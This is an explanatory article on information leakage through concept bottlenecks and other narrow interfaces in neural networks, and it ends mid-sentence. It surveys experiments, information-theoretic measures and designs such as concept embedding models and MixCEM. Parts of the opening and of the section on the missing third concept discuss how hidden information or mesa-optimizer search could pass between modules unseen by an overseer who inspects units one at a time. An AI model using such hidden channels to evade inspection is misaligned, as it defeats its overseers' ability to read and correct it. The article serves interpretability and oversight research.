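# Information leakage through narrow interfaces in neural networks

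## What a narrow interface is and how to count what passes through it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. Most networks are hard to interpret because their intermediate results are long lists of unnamed numbers. Some designers therefore divide a network into modules and connect them only through an interface, a small set of variables with a declared meaning. The variables may be a list of named properties, a short code or a sentence of English. Leakage is information that an interface carries beyond its declared meaning, and experimenters have found it in many such networks.

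The design limits what two modules can exchange, for example to ten named values. It seems that a person overseeing the system could then read everything that passes between them, and that no hidden plan could span both modules without showing up in those values.

This hope bears on what *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a mesa-optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because it searches for nothing, though the person who designed it was one. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one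 the programmers set. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would score the same in training either way.

Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, so an overseer would want to look inside. A modular design might prevent a search from spreading across modules if the interface between them is too narrow to carry candidate plans and their scores. A wider interface could carry these, but it might also let the overseer see the search if it is legible. The interface isn't legible if it carries information that its labels don't describe.

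### The concept bottleneck model

The interface with the clearest labels is a list of concepts that people have named in advance. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) studies networks built around such a list. An encoder g takes an input x, for example a photograph of a bird, and outputs k numbers, one for each concept, such as "has black wings". A label predictor f then predicts the answer, here the species, from those k numbers alone, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues turned an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM) by resizing one layer to k units and adding a training penalty for every unit that fails to match its concept.

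Part of the attraction is that a person can correct the model. In an intervention, someone replaces a predicted concept with its true value, and the predictor recomputes the answer. Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, using ten concepts that describe features such as bone spurs to predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. Supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

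They trained the two halves in three ways, and the choice affects what can travel between them. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the true concepts while the predictor separately learns to get from the true concepts to the label. The predictor meets the encoder's output only after training, so it has had no chance to learn to use anything except the true values. In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts first and then stays fixed while the predictor learns from the encoder's actual outputs, quirks included. In joint training both halves learn together, by minimising

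label loss + λ × (sum of the k concept losses),

where a loss is a measure of error and λ sets the weight of the concepts. A mistake about the species now changes the encoder as well as the predictor. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. As λ shrinks to zero, the concepts drop out and an ordinary network with a thin layer in the middle remains.

On the bird photographs, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of the test images, the joint model 20%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. Concept error rates hardly differed, at 3.4% for the independent and sequential models and 3.1% for the joint model. The joint model may classify birds better than the other two because its concepts are slightly more accurate, or because its concept layer also carries other information. Concept accuracy isn't enough to tell which, because it measures only whether each unit's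 yes-or-no prediction is correct.

The units often pass on a real number rather than a yes or a no. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes hard concepts, where a threshold turns the encoder's probability into a yes or a no, from soft concepts, which keep the probability. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues passed on logits, which are raw scores that can take any real value and can be converted into probabilities. There is no "true" logit to copy in when intervening on such a model, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th percentile of the scores seen in training for a no and to the 95th for a yes. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, found that continuous concepts clearly dominate.

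The survey also states the design's underlying assumption that, once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the label. If this assumption is false, the concept set is incomplete. The model then either does worse at its task or passes the missing information through the concept layer in unlabelled form.

### Four quantities

Measuring how much information passes through an interface requires a unit, the bit, and four ideas from information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) explains the bit using a relay, a switch with two stable positions, which can store one bit. N relays have 2^N joint states, so they can store N bits.

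Entropy, written H(A), is the uncertainty about a variable A, measured in bits. It equals −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the probability that A takes the value a. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a yes/no attribute that holds for one photograph in ten has only 0.47 bits, because guessing "no" is right nine times in ten.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another: I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. If half of 200 equally common species have black wings, then learning whether a bird's wings are black leaves 100 candidates and gives 1 bit about the species. Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is the number of bits that B adds about A for someone who already knows C, so a second report of the same wing colour adds 0 bits.

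The capacity of an interface is the most information it can carry per use, under any code. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols, which has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol. He points out that the actual rate depends on the source feeding the machine. If the source always repeats one letter, the teletype transmits no information, though its capacity is unchanged.

Processing cannot add information about the input, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If the input X affects the answer Ŷ only through the interface Z, then I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z). A predictor that receives only a yes or no to "Are the wings black?" can get at most one bit of information about the photograph, however large the predictor is.

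The capacity of an interface therefore limits how much information can reach anything downstream, provided no side channel bypasses it. By the same inequality, good downstream performance implies that a minimum amount of information passed through the interface. Fano's inequality, a standard companion result, converts an error rate into this minimum. A model that correctly names one of 200 equally common species 80% of the time must have received at least 5.4 bits about the species. If the true values of the listed concepts could supply only 3 of those bits, at least 2.4 arrived by some other means.

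### Three widths of one interface

An interface can be narrow in its stated content, its capacity, or the information it sends. The stated content is the information that its labels describe. The capacity is the most information it could carry. The information sent is what a particular trained network actually passes through it, measured as the mutual information I(X;Z) between the input X and the interface's value Z. The information sent cannot exceed the capacity, but the architecture of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) does not restrict it to the stated content.

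The bird photographs show how much the three can differ. They come from a public collection of 11,788 images of 200 species. Crowdworkers marked 312 yes/no attributes on each image. Their marks were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Naming one of 200 equally common species | 7.6 |
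| The true values of all 112 concepts | at most 7.6 |
| Picking out one of the 11,788 photographs | 13.5 |
| Capacity of 112 yes/no values | 112 |
| Capacity of 112 values with ten readable levels each | 372 |
| Space taken by 112 numbers of 32 bits | 3,584 |

The second row follows from the majority vote, which gives all birds of a species the same 112 values in the training data. The list therefore carries no information about a bird beyond its species. With 200 species, there are at most 200 different lists, so the true concepts together hold at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, or fewer if two species share a list.

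With yes/no values, the capacity of the 112 concepts is 112 bits, over 100 more than the stated content. Real values raise it quickly. Shannon calculates that a digit wheel with ten stable positions stores about 3.3 bits. A soft concept that the predictor can read to ten levels can store the same amount, although its label has only two values, yes and no. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the 112 concepts occupy about 470 times as many bits as the species name requires. That figure is an upper limit, and no trained network is likely to reach it, since noise and limited precision in the weights make much of the capacity unusable.

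The information sent is somewhere below the ceiling, and training on the concepts limits it less than one might expect. In the strictest case, every concept is either yes or no. An error rate of 3.4% then means that the encoder gets about four of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph. There are about 6.2 million ways to choose four concepts out of 112, so the pattern of mistakes alone could carry more than 22 bits, enough to give every photograph in the collection its own pattern. Real mistakes surely don't identify photographs this systematically, but high concept accuracy does not rule it out.

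With soft concepts, the encoder can leak information without making mistakes. For "black wings", it could output 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, and both would count as a correct yes. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards each unit for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding other information. They note that, in the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. They write the excess information in unit j as I(Z_j;X|C_j), the number of bits the unit provides about the input when the true concept is already known. The excess is zero exactly when the unit depends on the input only through its concept.

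*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage more narrowly. A concept leaks if its learned version has more mutual information with the label, or with the other concepts, than its true version has. The gap between 0.93 and 0.97 counts as leakage under both definitions, because it helps to tell crows from ravens. If the unit for black wings also varied with the brightness of the sky, Almudévar and colleagues would count that variation too, but Parisini and colleagues would count it only if brightness correlated with the species or with another concept in the layer. The wider definition is safer for someone worried about hidden coordination between modules, since a signal may be unrelated to the label.

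*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses a third, similar-looking formula, I(Y;X|C) > 0, to define "task leakage". The condition holds when the input X contains information about the label Y that the concepts C do not. For example, the label might change from an apple to some other red, edible thing while "red" and "edible" both stay true. If C stands for the true concepts, the formula does not include the transmitted values Z. It then measures how much information about Y the concept list lacks, and so how much a jointly trained encoder could gain by sending more than the list.

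### Amount and meaning

All of these quantities measure the number of bits, regardless of what the bits mean. Shannon deliberately excluded meaning because he considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem. Weaver, in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, separated the technical problem of how accurately symbols are transmitted from the semantic problem of how precisely they convey the desired meaning.

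An overseer has to deal with both, and the semantic problem can be serious even when few bits leak. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Whether it has spread is a yes or no, at most one bit, but leaking it could do more harm than leaking a thousand bits about the lighting in a photograph. If the number for tumour grade also encodes that bit, a clinician who reads the grade will misunderstand the recommendation, and one who corrects the grade will also alter the hidden bit.

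Whether a representation is legible also depends on who reads it, as Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. A concept can also have a familiar name but a different meaning from the one its user expects, in which case even an interface with no spare capacity would mislead. So for any narrow interface, we need to find out both how much information gets through and whether the person reading it can tell what that information means.

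## Soft concept bottlenecks: telling odd from even digits with irrelevant concepts

A unit labelled "leg colour" should depend on the pixels showing the bird's leg. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* using saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel of a photograph affects an output. On photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg under all three saliency methods. Joint and independent training gave the same result.

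Part of the reason may be that Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels. An encoder can then recognise the species from any part of the bird and output the leg colour that goes with it. Saliency maps in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) support this explanation, showing that the models could predict whether a bill was shorter than the head without using the relevant part of the image.

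Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods may suit concept models badly. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested models more directly in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They altered parts of the input that should not matter to a concept, for example by masking another concept's region, and measured how much the prediction changed. Many commonly used models failed this test, even on data that offered no shortcut to learn. Raman and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate problem from leakage, since a unit could use the whole bird to decide on the leg colour and still pass on only the leg colour.

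In a second experiment, Margeloiu and colleagues trained models on the knee X-rays with a single concept unit and compared each with an "oracle" that received the true value of the same concept. Across the ten concepts, the oracle's error in predicting the arthritis grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained single-concept models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single unit must therefore have carried much more information than its label describes.

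Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, because the sequential models performed about as well as the oracle. Their figures leave some doubt, since the sequential model had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and tied on the tenth.

### Parity from two absent digits

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested sequential training on a task for which the true concepts are useless. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, as odd or even. The model had two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images and balanced the rest so that half were odd.

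The correct value of both concepts was now "no" for every image. The encoder, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, learned to output low probabilities for both. It then stayed fixed while a second network of the same design learned to predict parity from those two probabilities alone. Mahinpei and colleagues expected 50% accuracy, because concept values that are the same for every image contain no information about parity, but the model reached 69%.

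The leak is small when measured in bits. By Fano's inequality, 69% accuracy on a balanced yes/no question requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer per image. The true concepts contain no information about the answer, so all of these bits are leakage.

Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with threes and fours. They replaced the second network with a nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the three training images with the most similar concept values and takes their majority label. Accuracy was 67%, and it dropped to 50.5% when they rounded the concepts to yes or no. Images of the same parity therefore tend to have similar soft values, and the result doesn't depend on a powerful predictor that works out an elaborate code.

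### How a soft value records position

To decide whether an image has a concept, an encoder computes a score s that is positive on one side of a boundary and negative on the other, with a larger absolute value the further the image lies from the boundary. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), turns this score into a probability, which is 0.5 on the boundary and gets closer to 0 or 1 further away. The probability is meant to express confidence in the concept, but it also gives the image's distance from the boundary.

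Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points in a plane. The clusters with the concept lie above the horizontal axis and those without it mirror them below, so the best straight boundary is the axis. Suppose the encoder outputs σ(height).

| Cluster centre | True concept | Soft value | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | no | 0.12 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | no | 0.27 | 1 |
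| (1, 1) | yes | 0.73 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | yes | 0.88 | 1 |

The true concept doesn't help predict the label, because "yes" and "no" each cover one cluster from each class. The soft value separates all four clusters. A predictor that outputs 1 for values between 0.2 and 0.5, and for values above 0.8, classifies every cluster centre correctly. In the experiment, the points were scattered around the centres, and accuracy was 86% with soft concepts and 49.5% with rounded ones.

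The parity test corresponds to a version where no point has the concept, so the encoder places its boundary beyond all the data. If the boundary is at height 6, a cluster at height 1 gets σ(−5) = 0.007 and a cluster at height 2 gets σ(−4) = 0.018. A person would read both values as a confident "no", but a predictor can tell them apart with a threshold at 0.01. On their dataset of this kind, Lockhart and colleagues measured 98% accuracy with soft values and 47% with rounded ones.

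Each unit's soft value records only a point's position along one direction, perpendicular to the boundary. In the table's example, (−1, 2) and (5, 2) both give 0.88 because they are the same distance from the boundary. How much a unit leaks about a task depends on how useful its direction is for that task.

An MNIST image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and Mahinpei and colleagues looked at the single direction along which their images varied most. Position along this direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. It had a correlation of −0.72 with the output for "is a four" and −0.67 with the output for "is a five". A deep network's boundary is curved, so treating it as straight is only approximate, but these correlations indicate that both irrelevant outputs carried imprecise information about an image's position along this direction.

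### Why sequential training does not help

Under sequential training, the encoder receives no training signal about parity, so it is not rewarded for encoding it. But its loss barely penalizes small differences among the low probabilities it gives to images without a four, and the predictor learns to use these differences.

Independent training keeps the predictor from learning the pattern, but it uses the same encoder as sequential training, so the same information still crosses the interface. A module later trained on those outputs could learn to use it. Training the sender without information about the receiver's task is therefore not enough to ensure that a narrow interface keeps the two modules apart.

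The amount of leakage also depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset with two input features, three mutually exclusive concepts and a yes/no label. A network given the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, while one given the two features reached 99.3%. The sequential concept model reached 95.9%, although its encoder predicted the right concept only 87% of the time. The encoder had passed on the two features with little change. When they applied a sigmoid, which squeezes large scores together, to the encoder's outputs, label accuracy fell to 89.5%.

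So a concept model's accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts matter to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a dataset where the predicted probability of increased tremors might be an excellent indicator of Parkinson's disease, even though actual tremors are barely related to the disease.

### A missing third concept

Joint training rewards the encoder for leaking information, most strongly when the concept list leaves out something the task needs. To study this, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and computed seven input features from them. The concepts were whether x, y and z were positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two of them were positive.

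The models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Half of the time, x and y have the same sign, which determines the answer. The other half, the answer depends on z alone. The true signs of x and y alone therefore allow an AUC of at most 0.875, and a network given those two signs scored exactly that.

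A jointly trained model with only two units, labelled "x is positive" and "y is positive", reached 0.999. Almost all the information about z that the task required must have passed through these two units. Mahinpei and colleagues then measured how well each unit alone predicted the sign of z in this model, in a model with all three concepts, and in one with a spare unlabelled unit.

| Model | AUC for z from the x unit | AUC for z from the y unit | AUC for z from the third unit |
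|---|---|---|---|
| Three labelled units | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.9995 |
| Two labelled units | 0.75 | 0.74 | no third unit |
| Two labelled units and one spare | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

In the two-unit model, the units still predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so a check of concept accuracy would have shown little wrong. Checking each unit separately for traces of z would have revealed some leakage but understated it. Neither unit alone, with an AUC of 0.75, could support nearly perfect answers in the cases that depend on z, but the two together did. An overseer who inspects an interface one variable at a time can therefore miss information that is spread across several.

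The first row is surprising because that model had a labelled unit for every concept, so z did not have to pass through the x and y units. Those units still revealed some of z. The label depends on all three concepts, and joint training lets the label influence every unit.

The spare unit was meant to hold the missing concept, z. With it, the x and y units revealed less about z than in the two-unit model, though still slightly more than in the complete model. What the spare unit learned varied widely between runs. Its AUC for z averaged 0.4 with a spread of 0.4. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since the sign can be reversed, so these figures suggest that the unit tracked z closely in some runs, sometimes with the sign reversed. In some runs it may also have carried information about x or y. The training objective doesn't specify which unit should hold the missing concept.

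A heavier weight λ on the concept losses limits this kind of leakage, but accuracy fell significantly when λ was large. The two-unit model's AUC stayed above 0.98 for every λ up to 0.1. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between units, but they could still predict concepts from units that were supposed to represent other concepts.

### Two reasons why leakage pays

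In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) found two reasons why models with soft concepts predict labels better than models restricted to hard ones.

The first is an incomplete concept set. In their example, an animal classifier has the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cannot distinguish a cat from a dog. A jointly trained encoder can still separate them by giving "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs. If the encoder lowers "tail" from 0.95 to 0.93 for a cat, the concept loss rises by only about 0.02, while the label loss can fall from 0.69, the loss for a 50/50 guess, to nearly zero.

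The second cause can operate even when the concept set is complete. An ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately, so it can't express that some combinations are impossible. Suppose it can't tell whether an animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 0.5. Treating the two as independent gives a probability of 0.25 to an animal with both and 0.25 to an animal with neither. A predictor that accepts only yes/no concepts has to handle these impossible combinations, but one that sees the soft values can learn what the pair "0.5, 0.5" usually means, and so learns about the encoder's behavior rather than about animals.

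To isolate the second cause, Havasi and colleagues used two datasets with complete concept sets, the bird photographs and a set of hospital records with 22 concepts. They let the encoder use its earlier concept predictions when making the next one, so that it could learn which concepts occur together. For birds with hard concepts, the share of images with all 112 concepts correct rose from 68% to 81%. Species accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7%, one percentage point below the best soft model. Leakage may therefore occur even when a designer has listed every relevant concept, if the encoder predicts each concept independently.

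Their results also give an idea of how much the units' labels can differ from the information the units carry. A soft joint model with λ = 0.01 named the species correctly on 82% of images but got all 112 concepts right on only 0.1%. A single mistake counts as failure on this second measure, but soft models that gave the concepts more weight scored between 46% and 48%.

Those higher scores fit the idea that encoders recognise the species first. The independent and sequential models of Koh and colleagues got 3.4% of individual concepts wrong. If these mistakes were spread randomly, only about 2% of images would have none. A score near 50% means that the mistakes are concentrated in some of the images, as they would be if an encoder mistook one species for another and got many attributes wrong at once.

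Leakage also undermines interventions, where a person corrects the model's concept values, because each correction deletes any other information the soft value encoded. Havasi and colleagues found that soft sequential and joint models quickly got worse as more concepts were corrected, and still misclassified images even when given the true value of every concept.

### Random concepts

If each soft concept records an image's position along one direction, a long list of concepts records its position along many directions, and what the concepts are called hardly matters. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of digit images and defined each concept by whether an image lay on a particular side of one boundary. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using 0, 1, 6 and 7.

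With the encoder's soft predictions of these concepts, accuracy was 59% for one concept, 83% for ten and 92% for a hundred. The true yes/no values of the same hundred concepts gave 78%, and a network given all the pixels reached 99%. The soft predictions did this well even though the boundaries were not very diverse. Mahinpei and colleagues drew every pixel's coefficient from between 0 and 1, so each concept mostly measured the total amount of ink.

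Random concepts can preserve so much information for a simple algebraic reason. Many recent concept models compute each concept's score as a weighted sum of the d final features of an existing image network. Suppose there are two features, p and q, and two meaningless concepts with scores a = 2p + q and b = p − q. Anyone who knows a and b can recover p = (a + b)/3 and q = (a − 2b)/3. If p = 3 and q = 1, for instance, the scores are 7 and 2, and the formulas return 3 and 1. The predictor doesn't have to recover the features explicitly, because any weighted sum of p and q that would answer the question equals some weighted sum of a and b.

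With d features and at least d random concepts, the same argument holds with probability 1. For a smaller number k, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a limit on the loss. They consider any linear function of the features, f(z) = wᵀz + b, and a concept layer with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. The best linear function of the k concept scores approximates f with an expected squared error of at most

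λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w and λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction (it has nothing to do with the λ of joint training). The proof splits w into two parts. One part lies in the k-dimensional space that the concepts span, and the predictor can reproduce it exactly. The other part is lost. Since the space is random, it captures on average a fraction k/d of the squared length of w, which leaves 1 − k/d. With 512 features, 256 random concepts lose half of the squared length, and 512 lose nothing.

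Classification tolerates more error than this bound suggests, because a score can be somewhat wrong and still favour the right class. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found this with CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in one shared space. They set each concept's value to the similarity between a photograph and a phrase. On the bird photographs, 512 phrases made of random English words did as well as 512 descriptions written by the language model GPT-3. Cutting the number to 256 did little harm, but at 64 the random words fell far behind. Yan and colleagues conjecture that random phrases point in nearly perpendicular directions, so together they preserve the image's features. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions. They preserved less when there were many phrases, but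 did better than random words when there were few and meaning mattered more.

### Limiting the number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues concluded that accuracy means little unless one also limits how many concepts a model can draw on. They defined the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of concepts that have a non-zero weight for a class:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes).

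The VLG-CBM paper recommends comparing models at an NEC of 5, so that a person can inspect every concept behind a decision. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an untrained random concept layer came close to the best possible accuracy when the NEC was large. At an NEC of 5, the random layer's accuracy was 68%, compared with 89% for VLG-CBM, the paper's own model.

The limit works less well on other data. With a base network already trained on bird species, random concepts still scored 69% at an NEC of 5, compared with 54% for an earlier method with meaningful concepts and 77% for the ordinary network. The random layer had 512 units, and each species could use the five that suited it best. NEC also counts units without measuring how much information each one holds. If a predictor can distinguish ten levels of each soft value, five values can carry 16.6 bits, more than twice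 the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found a serious case of this in VLG-CBM itself. That model gets its concept labels from an automatic object detector, which saves work by looking for a concept only in photographs of classes that a language model has assigned that concept to. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with nonsense such as "bird pizza" and changed nothing else. The model still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per decision. If the detector can mark "bird pizza" only in photographs of one species, learning that concept is almost the same as learning to recognize the species.

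When De Santis and colleagues made the detector look for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially for both nonsense and real concepts, and real concepts did slightly better when only a few contributed to each decision. The researchers also built a model whose concepts come from the base network's own features. It clearly beat its nonsense version at three to five concepts per decision, but the two were similar at ten or more. Even with tight limits on the number of concepts per decision, models trained on nonsense words scored far above chance.

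## Concept embeddings and side channels: is leakage always harmful?

Unlike the models in the parity test and the experiments with random concepts, some models are designed to carry information beyond their listed concepts, because a concept list rarely contains everything a task needs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained models on the bird photographs with all 112 concepts and again with a random quarter of them. With fewer concepts, the species accuracy of an ordinary, jointly trained CBM fell from 71% to 56%. Two designs that carry extra information lost much less. A hybrid model fell from 74% to 72%, and a concept embedding model fell from 77% to 74%.

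### Free units and pairs of vectors

A hybrid model adds unlabelled units to the concept layer. Mahinpei and colleagues, for example, added one. The predictor receives both labelled and unlabelled units, but the concept loss applies only to the labelled ones, so the unlabelled units are a side channel. When a person corrects a concept, only its labelled unit changes.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra room inside each concept instead. For every concept, their network computes two vectors (lists of m numbers) from the image. One, c⁺, stands for the concept being present, and the other, c⁻, for its being absent. A small scoring function reads both vectors and outputs the probability p that the concept is present. The predictor then receives the mixture

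p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

With m = 16, a list of 112 concepts fills 1,792 numbers instead of 112. To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0, so that the predictor receives pure c⁺ or pure c⁻. But the network still computes both vectors from the image, and whatever else they encode survives the correction. Suppose that m = 2 and that the encoder has wrongly given "black wings" a probability of 0.1 for two birds:

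| Bird | c⁺ | c⁻ | Sent at p = 0.1 | Sent after correction to "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Raven | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (0.4, 3) | (4, 3) |

The correction repairs the left-hand number, which records wing colour, but doesn't change the right-hand number, which distinguishes crows from ravens. In an ordinary soft CBM, the same correction would set the concept's value to 1 for both birds and erase the difference.

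During training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced p with the true value a quarter of the time, so that the predictor would learn to respond to such swaps. The resulting models became much more accurate as people corrected concepts. Hybrid models with equally large concept layers started out accurate, but corrections had little effect on them, and they soon fell behind models with one number per concept. This is probably because joint training lets the predictor get the species from the free units, so it has little need for the labelled ones.

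Several results in the 2022 paper point to leakage, although it presents them mostly as strengths. Photographs with similar vectors for "has white wings" tended to show birds of the same species, so the vectors recorded more than wing colour. The models also tolerated a few wrong corrections, and the paper suggests that the "incorrect" vectors still carry useful information about the task. In another test, the researchers trained a model on 28 of the bird concepts and fitted a simple linear classifier to its vectors. The classifier predicted the other 84 concepts with 94% accuracy. Some of that accuracy is expected, because bird attributes occur together and the true values of 28 concepts would already predict many of the others.

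### Objections to leakage

Parisini and colleagues take the results for embedding models as a warning. They describe these models as leaking task information by design, and their leakage scores also showed leakage between concepts. They found substantial leakage at every setting they tried, and they argue that good results under intervention do not prove its absence. In the example of the crow and the raven, the predictor has the right wing colour after a correction and still has the hidden number, so its answer may well improve even though the leakage remains.

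The critics' main concern is that leakage makes the model's answers harder to explain. If the vector for "black wings" also identifies the species, a user can't use the displayed concepts to reconstruct how the model reached its answer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* takes the middle position that well-controlled leakage about the task can be useful when the concept list is incomplete, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable, because a concept that encodes other concepts no longer matches its own meaning.

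A more practical objection comes from tests on inputs that differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, to the test photographs. With the short concept list, noise in 5% of the pixels cut a concept embedding model's species accuracy from 74% to 24%. A person can often still recognise a bird's features in such a photograph, so corrections ought to help here.

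Once the researchers had corrected every concept, an ordinary CBM did equally well on noisy and clean photographs, because each correction replaced a value computed from the image with a constant. The concept embedding model still did significantly worse on noisy photographs, because its c⁺ and c⁻ were still computed from the noisy image and fell outside the range of vectors that the predictor had been trained on. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

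They also set a minimum standard for any model that accepts corrections. It should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone. On noisy inputs, the existing models with embeddings or side channels usually fell below an estimate of that level, so they would have done better without the leaked information.

Backgrounds caused similar trouble in TravelingBirds, a version of the bird data in which each species tends to appear against a particular background during training, but not in the test. Even after the researchers had corrected every concept, a concept embedding model with extra training for interventions did over ten percentage points worse than their own model, MixCEM. Since both models had the same correct concepts, the gap probably comes from what their vectors still recorded about the scene.

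MixCEM splits each vector into a fixed part, which is the same for all images, and a residual computed from the particular image:

c⁺ = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × residual,

and likewise for c⁻. H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. At p = 0.5 it equals 1 and the residual vanishes. At p = 0.95 it is about 0.29, so 71% of the residual gets through. The idea is that encoders are less certain about unfamiliar images, and the model then falls back on the fixed vectors. In training, the researchers also dropped residuals at random and added a loss for wrong answers based on the fixed vectors and true concepts alone.

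MixCEM met the minimum standard on most tasks. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts, its accuracy under intervention was up to about 48% better than a concept embedding model's. But if noise makes a concept unreadable even to the expert, nobody can correct it and the poisoning may persist. With an incomplete set of concepts, the model also doesn't always regain its accuracy on clean images. The formula doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar image will shut off the leak, since an encoder can be confidently wrong. Multiplying a residual by 0.1 also doesn't delete information from it. This reduces the residual's effect on this predictor's answer, but another module could learn to extract the information from the smaller numbers.

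### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led both papers, has since argued against treating all leakage as a fault in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Concept lists are incomplete because labelling concepts is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that future tasks will need. Lists that language and vision models generate automatically are also incomplete, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. An accurate model therefore has to find the missing information elsewhere in the image. For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers should try to control leakage rather than eliminate it.

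The paper defines benign leakage by splitting the representation of each concept i into a part that an intervention changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual, Rᵢ. Together the residuals form R. Two conditions must hold approximately:

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residuals contain all the information about the label Y that the image X has and the true concepts C lack.
- Localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where Ĉ₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ are the representations and true values of all the other concepts. The part that an intervention changes tells the predictor as much about the label as the true concept would.

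Suppose a dataset contains four equally common birds: ravens (large and black), jackdaws (small and black), swans (large and white) and terns (small and white). The only listed concept is "black". Identifying the bird takes 2 bits, and the concept supplies 1. If the residual encodes the bird's size, it supplies the other bit, and both sufficiency and localisation hold. If it encodes the bird's name instead, sufficiency still holds but localisation fails. The unit for "black" then adds 0 bits instead of 1, and correcting it may not change the prediction.

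To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual joint loss:

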